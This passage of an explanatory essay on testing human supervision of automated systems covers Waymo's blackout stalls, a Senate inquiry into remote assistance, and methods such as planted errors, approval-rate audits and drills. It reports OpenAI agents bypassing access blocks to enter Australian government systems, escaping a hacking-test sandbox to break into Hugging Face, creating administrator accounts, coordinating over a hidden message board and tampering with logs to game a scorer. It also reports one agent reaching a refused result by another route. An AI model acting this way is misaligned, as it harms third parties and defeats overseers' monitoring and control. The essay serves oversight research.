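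City legislators held a hearing on 2 March 2026, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarised. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended its service. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters who were responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

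The cars correctly recognised an unusual situation and asked remote staff to check it, but too few people were free to answer. If 1,500 cars each made one 30-second request at the same time, Waymo's 70 or so remote staff would need about eleven minutes to answer them all, and a car crossing several dark junctions might ask more than once.

A stopped car that is waiting for an answer is fairly safe for its passengers, but it endangers others if it is in a lane that an ambulance needs. A test with one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have found nothing wrong, since the car would have sent its request, received an answer and driven on.

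Waymo told the hearing that the surge also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, which affected people trying to move the cars. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. First responders removed at least two cars themselves, which the city and Waymo agreed should not be their job.

Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there were per remote worker, or when it would have more capacity, so the legislators could not check whether it would handle the next blackout better.

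If the software changes make cars ask for confirmation less often, people will check fewer of the cars' decisions. That seems reasonable at dark traffic lights, where the traffic rule is simple. But the figure of 7,000 crossings only weakly supports checking less, because it doesn't separate crossings a person confirmed from those the car made alone.

In Koopman's terms, confirming that a car may cross a dark junction is "Decide & Approve", while clearing a city of stopped cars is incident response. Staff trained to answer short questions may not have the authority or the skill to withdraw a whole fleet from the streets. If remote advisers share responsibility for safety, as Koopman argues, having too few of them is a safety failure as well as poor service.

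The SFCTA says the city expects Waymo to obey emergency geofences and the communication rules in AB 1777, a California law on how driverless cars and first responders interact. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, and one drawn around a fire can keep cars out of the area. Such a geofence overrides the whole fleet, and if the cars receive it automatically, no one would have to answer a telephone.

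### Seven companies and a school bus

On 3 February 2026, a month before the hearing, US Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff stepped in, where they worked, what qualifications they had, how long signals took to travel, and how the companies protected the connection against attack. All seven refused to say how often staff stepped in. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate whether a company has enough people on duty.

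The companies were more open about delay. Senator Markey's office published these averages, which cover the signal's journey in one direction.

| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 from staff to car |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

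Worst-case delays were 500 milliseconds for May Mobility and 333 milliseconds for Zoox. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on how much delay is dangerous when staff only give advice.

Signal delay matters less for a car that gets advice from remote staff than for one driven remotely, because the advised car is often standing still. A signal takes about half a second to travel to Waymo's overseas staff and back. In that time a pedestrian walks about 70 centimetres and a car at 25 mph travels more than five metres. The remote adviser also needs time to look at the scene and decide, probably several seconds, which the companies' figures leave out. A delay test should therefore measure the time from the car's request to the car's response, with a real person answering.

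Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. The research on remote driving applies directly to those staff, which makes the missing figure more worrying.

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff outside the United States. Half of its remote workforce is overseas, some of it in the Philippines. Waymo requires the overseas staff to hold a local driving licence, but not an American one. The senator's office considers this an unprecedented safety risk. That seems too strong, because its report doesn't compare the error rates of staff with and without American licences. But traffic rules differ between countries, and an American licence would at least be a check that staff had learned the American rules.

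Every company also told the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had followed it. According to the senator's office, the car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. This case disproves any claim that cars always reject bad advice, but it can't show how often they follow it.

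In Austin the problem was visible and the car asked a worker for help, but the worker gave the wrong answer and the car followed it. The senator's office asks why the car obeyed. It also asks whether the worker held an American licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture, both of which are guesses about the cause.

A self-driving car may be able to reject a remote worker's advice only if it has better information than the worker. If the worker tells it to drive on and its sensors detect a child in front of the bumper, it can refuse. But if it requested help because it could not tell whether it had to stop for a school bus, it has no independent way to check the reply. Cars are therefore least able to reject bad advice on the questions they send to remote workers. A second remote worker could check the answers to a few high-risk questions, such as those about school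 buses, but this would need more staff.

Several companies said that if their cars can't reach remote staff in time, they fall back on a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over. The senator's office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without help. Many of Waymo's cars stalled in traffic lanes during the blackout, which supports the office's doubt.

The inquiry revealed new information but did not itself change any rules. The senator's office found no federal standards for remote assistance and urged policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further.

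### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the first under 18 June. An agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Australian officials said the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

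The database's summary gives only one date, so it doesn't show how long the access went unnoticed or how quickly OpenAI told the government. But it does suggest a missed escalation. Each access block was a refusal, and it is easy to program an agent to escalate after repeated refusals. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If the agent had stopped and told its user that the site was refusing access, it would have left the decision to a person.

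The second incident, in July, was larger. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, much as Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic braking to test its own system. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

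| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashes, staff find that agents have taken it over, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
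| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use and training of the main model involved |

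OpenAI first failed to override the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff had traced the alert to the test but decided to let the test continue. On 5 July they shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the fault to the software's supplier. They had fixed the software, but the agents that had exploited it were running hacking tests again two days later.

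Escalation between people also failed. One team noticed the message board in May, but OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

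Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI first contacted the company on 17 July, as a worried customer asking about its own data. It told Hugging Face about the agents nine days after the break-in began.

Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In the meantime, the agents created another administrator account for themselves. Over the following hours, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Accounts and files that an agent leaves behind can keep working after it has stopped, so a test of a stop command should also check what is left.

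OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if it sets off an alert severe enough to page them and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would probably have required staff to stop the test on 27 June unless they could show that it was harmless. The rule will cause more needless stops, which delay research, but a delayed test does much less harm than a break-in at another company. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

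OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate about its own system and in hindsight. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so the new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the extra warning.

Earlier, the agents had asked each other for help instead of asking people. OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of the incident. In May, an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents to upload the file. Over time, notes like this turned into the message board. If a test rewards an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, the agent has less reason to look for a way around the obstacle.

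OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. This matters for supervision because staff and investigators depend on logs too.

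The outside review was narrower than the NTSB's investigation in Tempe because OpenAI set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The web version by Wijk and colleagues gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before OpenAI's response on 19 and 20 July. The review also concentrated on what the agents did rather than on why staff let the test continue, so the main public account of the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI.

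### The overrides that nobody investigates

Agencies open investigations when something has gone wrong, so the files contain few successful overrides. Suppose one fleet has 1,000 dangerous moments in a year and its supervisors prevent an accident in 990 of them, while another has 20 and its supervisors prevent an accident in ten. Each fleet has ten accidents, and all twenty reports would describe a failed override, even though the first group of supervisors succeeded 99% of the time and the second only 50%.

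Uber's records contain an example of this selection. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In one, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. If the driver had also missed the parked car, the override would not have been counted among these incidents.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious network activity by design, so the alert of 27 June was weaker evidence of trouble than it now seems. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The on-call staff made an understandable mistake if 200 earlier alerts had all been false, but they were careless if there had been only three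 and two were real.

It is also hard to tell from a case report which remedy worked. By the time Uber resumed testing, it had lowered its top speed, changed its software, added a second person and installed a new camera. Any of these changes could have explained a later drop in crashes, and testing on a one-mile loop would have produced too few dangerous moments to show which one mattered.

Companies hold some of the missing evidence. When one of Uber's safety drivers took over, the tablet showed two buttons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a takeover without danger. Drivers pressed a button within seconds and under no threat of an inquiry, though they might still have exaggerated the danger to justify stepping in. If Uber's engineers had replayed the takeovers marked as hazardous to see which ones prevented a crash, and counted the crashes that still happened, they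 could have estimated before anyone died what share of potential crashes the drivers were preventing.

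## How to detect weak supervision

Uber could have used its own takeover records to estimate how many crashes its safety drivers prevented. Most organisations have no such records, because their supervisors may go months without a dangerous moment, or may miss one without finding out. These organisations have to create test cases, re-examine past decisions or run drills. Each of these methods can make weak supervision look strong, so it helps to use at least two that go wrong in different ways.

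### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners look for bombs and guns that almost no passenger carries. To test them, many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual and then learns whether they missed a false weapon. The airport records the share of these false weapons that each screener catches, called the hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. The false weapons also improve screening, because people report rare targets less readily and the images make weapons appear more often.

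Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, checked how convincing the projected images are. At the European airport they studied, the average hit rate was 88%. Of the 600 images they asked 51 screeners to rate, 34% were judged unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, or it lay in an unlikely place for a terrorist to put it, such as on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

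Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% hit rate overstates the share of real weapons the screeners would find. If they caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones was about 82%. Hit rates are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the false images also tend to do well in their certification test.

A false image tests only the person at the X-ray screen. In a covert test, an undercover inspector tries to carry a forbidden item through the whole checkpoint. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that US inspectors had got weapons or explosive materials through 95% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with a screener's hit rate, because a checkpoint can fail in many ways. Later that year, the inspector general responsible for covert tests told the U.S. Congress that technology and procedures were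 to blame as well as human error.

Covert tests can mislead too. The GAO, which audits US government agencies for Congress, reported that the airport security agency had overstated its screeners' performance in one of its own test programmes. The agency discovered this when an independent contractor ran tests. Some airports had also failed to report their results. After a later review, the GAO recommended that the agency examine what affects the "covertness and consistency" of its tests, according to HSToday. Local managers who have to answer for the results have little reason to stop staff from hearing about a test beforehand. An organisation should therefore have someone outside the supervised team run at least some of its tests.

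### Test sets in breast screening

Breast-screening programmes in high-income countries find about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Look how far we have come*. With so few cancers, auditing the real results of one reader (a radiologist or other specialist who examines mammograms) can take several years.

The UK therefore also tests its breast screening readers on old cases. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme, PERFORMS, which is compulsory for every reader. Each set has 60 cases, including more difficult cancers than a reader would normally meet, and a new set comes out twice a year. The organisers know the right answers, so they can count false alarms as well as misses. When needless recalls of healthy women were rising, they added an optional set that concentrated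 on harmless features that look suspicious, and 409 readers took it. Measuring false overrides by the supervisors of an AI system requires similar cases, in which the output looks odd but is correct.

The readers know they are being tested, so they may concentrate harder than usual. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) checked whether the scores reflect real performance by comparing the scores of 447 readers with three years of their actual screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice had significantly higher scores than those who found few and recalled many women needlessly.

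Test scores are only weakly linked to any one reader's real results, though. The comparison sorted readers into four groups by their real results, and the reported statistics imply that these groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. The true link may be stronger, because four groups are a coarse measure and the real results are noisy. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* found a larger correlation (0.69) between readers' sensitivity on a test set and the later change in their cancer detection rate, but it had only 41 readers. A test set seems a fair way to find out whether a department has a problem, but it is a poor basis for dismissing someone.

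### Planting errors in an AI system's output

A company can combine the two approaches by hiding errors with known answers in a supervisor's normal work:

1. Collect real errors from incidents, complaints and near misses, and write variations on them.
2. Insert them at random moments, in the same format as the system's ordinary output.
3. Make sure that a missed error does no harm. Anthropic did this in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers by changing only the text on the screen.
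4. Tell the supervisor straight after each decision.
5. Count the planted errors caught, and also the correct outputs that the supervisor stopped in the same period.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies test their internal supervision by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all their AI agents' work and measuring the share of flaws that gets past both the automated monitors and the people. At these companies, monitors check most of what agents do, and people see very little of it. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50.

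Losses at each stage of supervision multiply, as they do over the steps of an override. Suppose monitors flag 90 of 100 planted flaws, people have time to review half of those flags, and they recognise 80% of the flaws they review. A test of the reviewers alone would give a catch rate of 80%, but the company would stop only 36 of the 100 flaws.

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors. They say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They acknowledge that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often reviewers catch real ones, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

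The choice of planted errors can also bias the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Human reviewers may differ, but missing information seems hard for anyone to notice. A company that plants only wrong statements would not learn whether its staff notice when an AI summary leaves out a patient's allergy.

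Writing convincing errors, and replacing them once staff recognise them, costs more than the supervisors' time unless each decision is slow.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the supervisor may be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. With 200 caught out of 250, the interval narrows to about 75% to 84%. If one supervisor catches 40 of 50 and a colleague catches 45 of 50, the difference could easily be chance.

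It takes far fewer tests to expose supervision that hardly works. If a supervisor's true catch rate were 10%, the chance of catching none of 30 planted errors would be:

0.9³⁰ = 0.04

A supervisor who catches none of 30 therefore probably has a true catch rate below 10%.

Small tests can also flag supervisors wrongly. Suppose a company has 20 supervisors who each have a true catch rate of 80%, and it retrains anyone who catches fewer than 35 of 50 errors. Each supervisor has about a 3% chance of falling below that line by bad luck, so there is a nearly even chance that the company will retrain at least one of them unnecessarily. It should retest people before acting on a low score.

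If a supervisor makes 100 decisions a day and one contains a planted error, testing them on 50 planted errors takes ten weeks. Planting five a day shortens this to two weeks, but if only 1% of the real output is wrong, errors become about six times as common as usual, and people find errors more readily when they are common. A company that stops planting errors after two weeks will therefore probably get worse supervision than it measured. Airports avoid this by inserting fake weapons all year round.

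Planted errors spread evenly over the shift also show when attention fades. Airports already assume that attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, quotes the EU rule that screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least ten.

### Approval rates

Planting errors takes work, whereas most software already logs approval rates. But a 97% approval rate, like that of Claude Code's users, doesn't show whether a supervisor is careful. In a hypothetical example, two supervisors each answer 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. One refuses exactly those 30 and the other refuses 30 requests roughly at random, so both approve 97%.

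| | Careful supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Dangerous requests found when an expert re-checks 100 approvals | 0 | About 3 |
| Planted errors caught | 20 of 20 | Usually 0 or 1 of 20 |

The approval rate needs a second measure, which the last two rows provide. Re-checking real approvals avoids unrealistic test cases, but it needs an expert and, when dangerous requests are rare, a large sample. If only one approval in 1,000 were dangerous, a re-check of 100 would find no dangerous approvals about 90% of the time.

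A rising approval rate is an ambiguous sign of weak supervision. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code changes in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall, and the AI-written changes weren't getting shorter.

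Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably getting used to approving. They reason that reviewers with good reason to trust the code more would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. Better code would therefore also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Planting a few bugs in the code each reviewer checked might have shown whether they were still inspecting it closely.

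They suggest "streak audits", in which a second person looks at any long run of approvals by one reviewer. The length that triggers an audit should depend on how often the machine's requests deserve approval. If 97% do, a careful supervisor will approve all of any given 50 requests about 22% of the time, so auditing every run of 50 would mostly flag careful people.

Interviews and user reports help explain a high approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, says that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but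 the script can contain anything. Before testing its staff, a company should count how many have switched prompts off and check whether a knowledgeable person could judge the remaining prompts.

Frequent interruptions are weak evidence that users would stop an agent from doing something dangerous. People interrupt Claude Code mostly for other reasons, such as missing context or slowness.

### Seconds per decision

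In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment and diagnosis didn't match the insurer's list, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. But patients may still get the bill if the insurer rejects their claims.

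At an average of 1.2 seconds each, rejecting 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. At one minute each, it would take 5,000 hours. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the average is strong evidence that the doctors weren't judging individual cases, but it doesn't show that the rejections were wrong. If 500 claims had the same test and the same diagnosis, one careful decision could cover all of them, and the average could still be under two seconds per claim. To find out whether the rejections were right, an independent doctor would have to review a random sample of the claims using the patients' files. Appeals can't replace this review because they miss mistakes in claims that patients never appeal.

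Average decision time can also hide rushed decisions. A supervisor who spends one second on each of 90 requests and three minutes on each of ten others averages 19 seconds, which looks adequate. That is a good use of time if the ten were the dangerous requests, but not if the supervisor was doing something else during those three minutes. A better measure is the share of decisions made in less time than it takes to read the request. At four words a second, a 40-word request takes ten seconds to read.

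Mitchell and colleagues suggest two other patterns to look for. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or it may not rise when the agent's actions become more complex. The second is more useful because everyone gets faster with practice, but people who are really reading still need longer for complicated requests.

Measures of review time should exclude the time a task spends waiting for a reviewer. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between the submission of a code change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably waiting, since the reviewers also wrote less. A company that logged only the submission and review times might mistake the delay for more thorough review.

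### Checking whether the overrides were right

Decision times don't show whether an override was right. A panel of experts can judge that, as long as it looks at accepted outputs as well as overrides and doesn't know which is which. Suppose a supervisor handles 1,000 outputs, overrides 100 and accepts 900. The panel examines 50 of each. It finds that 30 of the overrides were justified and that 5 of the accepted outputs were wrong. Scaled up, this gives:

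- justified overrides: 60
- false overrides: 40
- errors missed: 90

Supervision can be weak even when 60% of overrides are justified. In this example, the supervisor caught 60 of the machine's 150 errors, a catch rate of 40%, but also made 40 correct results wrong. Supervision therefore only reduced the number of wrong results from 150 to 130.

The estimate of missed errors is also imprecise. Five wrong out of 50 is consistent with an error rate of about 4% to 21%, or roughly 40 to 190 missed errors among the 900. The panel should therefore spend most of its time on accepted outputs. Auditors usually focus on overrides instead, because they are more interesting to read.

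Where later outcomes are available, using them to judge supervision takes fewer resources. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log, for each AI-generated piece of work, whether and how a person reviewed it, which defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, after it, or after the work went into use. A growing share of defects found after review would be a warning sign. But companies give their riskiest work the closest review, so reviewed work may have more defects than unreviewed work even if the review is good.

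Random variation solves that problem. The bail researchers had to rely on the court's existing duty rota for it, but an organisation can create its own by withholding the AI's advice in a random sample of cases. The AI still records its answer, which the supervisor sees only after deciding. In this invented example, the AI is wrong in 80 of every 1,000 cases.

| Supervisor's correct decisions | Without advice | With advice |
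|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was right (920) | 790 | 870 |
| Cases where the AI was wrong (80) | 60 | 30 |
| All cases (1,000) | 850 | 900 |

The advice helps overall, so the organisation should keep it. But in the cases where the AI is wrong, the supervisor gets half as many right with the advice as without it, and the total doesn't show this.

In borderline cases, where either recommendation is defensible, an organisation can also randomise which one the software shows. If supervisors approve 95% of the cases marked "approve" and 10% of those marked "reject", they are mostly following the recommendation. If they approve about half of each, they are ignoring it. Both designs treat people differently at random, so they need ethical approval, and they are unsuitable where a wrong recommendation could do serious harm. They also need enough cases with a known right answer, or a panel to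 decide it.

### Drills

None of these methods shows whether a person can stop the machine in time. Testing that requires unannounced drills with whichever supervisor is on duty, at their usual post. Someone triggers a realistic alarm, and an observer records when the supervisor notices it, when they send the stop command and when the machine stops.

The last of these times is easy to leave out. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. A drill that ended when the review began would have recorded 18 minutes, about a tenth of the full delay.

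The drill should include a refusal as well as a stop. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A tester can refuse one action and then check whether the agent reaches the same result another way.

In a surge drill, staff receive many requests for help at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. The pass mark depends on how long a machine can safely wait. If ten people answer 30-second calls and no robot should wait more than two minutes, the team can handle 40 simultaneous calls. A drill with 40 calls tests whether the team works at that speed. A drill with 200 shows whether an overloaded team answers the most urgent calls first, stops the whole fleet, or works through the queue in order.

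Teams that review alerts can be far more exposed to a surge in work. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident at an AI company produced 5,000 flags and its staff kept reviewing about 50 cases a week, they would need about two years to clear them. The staff would work faster in an emergency, and a drill would show how much faster. If the testers planted a few real problems among the simulated flags, the drill would also show how many the staff missed at that speed.

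Drills have bigger drawbacks than the other methods because they interrupt real work, and stopping a walking robot may damage it or hurt someone. A controller who knows about the drill has to be able to call it off, for instance if a real emergency begins. Staff may also learn to treat alarms as drills. The best protection is a rule that they respond the same way every time and find out only afterwards whether it was a drill. This also limits how many drills can be run.

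### Watching the supervisor's eyes

Many partly automated cars monitor the driver with a camera that follows their gaze or sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel, and sound a warning when the driver seems inattentive. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of these safeguards. It looked at whether the car monitors both eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, and what it does if the driver still doesn't respond. Of 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

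Drivers can learn to satisfy an attention check while still looking away from the road. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with the Autopilot system for a month. The car judged their attention mainly by whether they moved the steering wheel slightly. After the first week, drivers let warnings escalate much less often, so the reminders did change their behavior. But as they learned how the reminders worked, they also looked away and did other things more often in the seconds around each one.

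A gaze camera is harder to fool than a sensor that registers a nudge of the steering wheel as attention. It would probably have caught the safety driver in Tempe looking away, but not the Volvo drivers who were looking at the object they hit. Attention sensing can therefore reveal failed supervision but can't confirm that supervision works. It is most useful where a supervisor has one scene to watch and seconds to react. It is less useful for work such as reviewing loan applications, where a person can look at the screen without reading it.

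### What courts and regulators ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, a kind of rule that Green considers easy to evade. To apply it, European courts and data-protection authorities have had to distinguish real human involvement from a formality.

The authorities' joint 2018 guidelines require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without any influence on it doesn't count.

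In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. In effect, it treated a very high rate of agreement between the score and the bank's decisions as evidence of who was deciding.

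In the same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found the human involvement to be little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and because nobody had heard the drivers' side.

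An organisation can ask itself the same questions: who can change a decision, how often that happens, what the reviewer looked at, and whether the records prove it. This audit costs little because it needs only interviews and logs, and it will expose sham supervision. But a qualified reviewer with full authority and a complete file could pass it and still miss most errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain why automation bias is hard for the law to deal with. Proving that it affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, which is difficult or impossible for many decisions. Randomly withholding the AI's advice provides this comparison for a group of cases, though not for any one person's case. A regulator could ask companies for this evidence.

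### The objection from the people under test

Supervisors may reasonably resent these checks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and tracking review times, but acknowledge that such measures are workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. A supervisor with a minimum reading time can leave the window open without reading, one with a maximum approval rate can refuse a few harmless requests, and one who fears planted errors can learn to recognise them instead of looking for real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise that last concern about airport screeners.

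Measures are harder to game when they are used in pairs. Refusing everything raises the catch rate but also the number of needless stops, and leaving the window open changes neither. How the employer uses the results probably matters more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. An employer can also tell staff in advance that planted errors exist, and publish only team-wide results. If supervisors are similarly skilled, ten who each see five planted errors give about as good an estimate of the team's catch rate as one who sees 50, but five errors are too few to rank individuals.

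The objection is strongest against cameras and individual scores. It is weak against drills, which test the alarm, the software and the staffing as much as the person. Drills could also protect supervisors, who often take the blame after an accident. If records showed that the whole team had been missing 60% of planted errors, and that managers knew, it would be much harder to blame one supervisor.

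### Warning signs, tests and remedies

| Warning sign | Test that confirms it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate close to 100%, or rising | Plant errors, or have an expert re-check random approvals | Let software handle routine requests and send people fewer, riskier ones |
| Many decisions take less time than reading would | Re-check a sample of the fastest decisions | Cut quotas, and allow batch decisions only for cases that really are alike |
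| Comments and questions dry up as approvals rise | Plant errors and compare defects found during and after review | Rotate reviewers, and show them defects that they missed |
| Users switch prompts off | Ask them what a few sample prompts would do if approved | Show the effect of a command as well as its text |
| Overrides are very rare, or often wrong | Blind panel on overrides and acceptances; withhold advice at random | Give supervisors information the machine lacks, and regular practice without it |
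| Errors slip through late in a shift | Compare catch rates by time since the last break | Short sessions with enforced breaks, as in airport screening |
| Staff answer alarms quickly, but the machine runs on | Unannounced drill, timed until everything has stopped | Let the first person to respond stop the machine without asking |
| Requests for help queue at busy times | Simulated surge | Reserve staff, a rule for urgent calls and a way to stop the whole fleet |
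| Drivers get few warnings but crash or brake late | Surprise hazard on a test track or in a simulator | Monitor gaze as well as hands, and practise takeovers |
| Reviewers can't recall changing a decision | Give them a clearly wrong case and see whether they can reverse it | Written authority to overrule the machine, and no penalty for using it |
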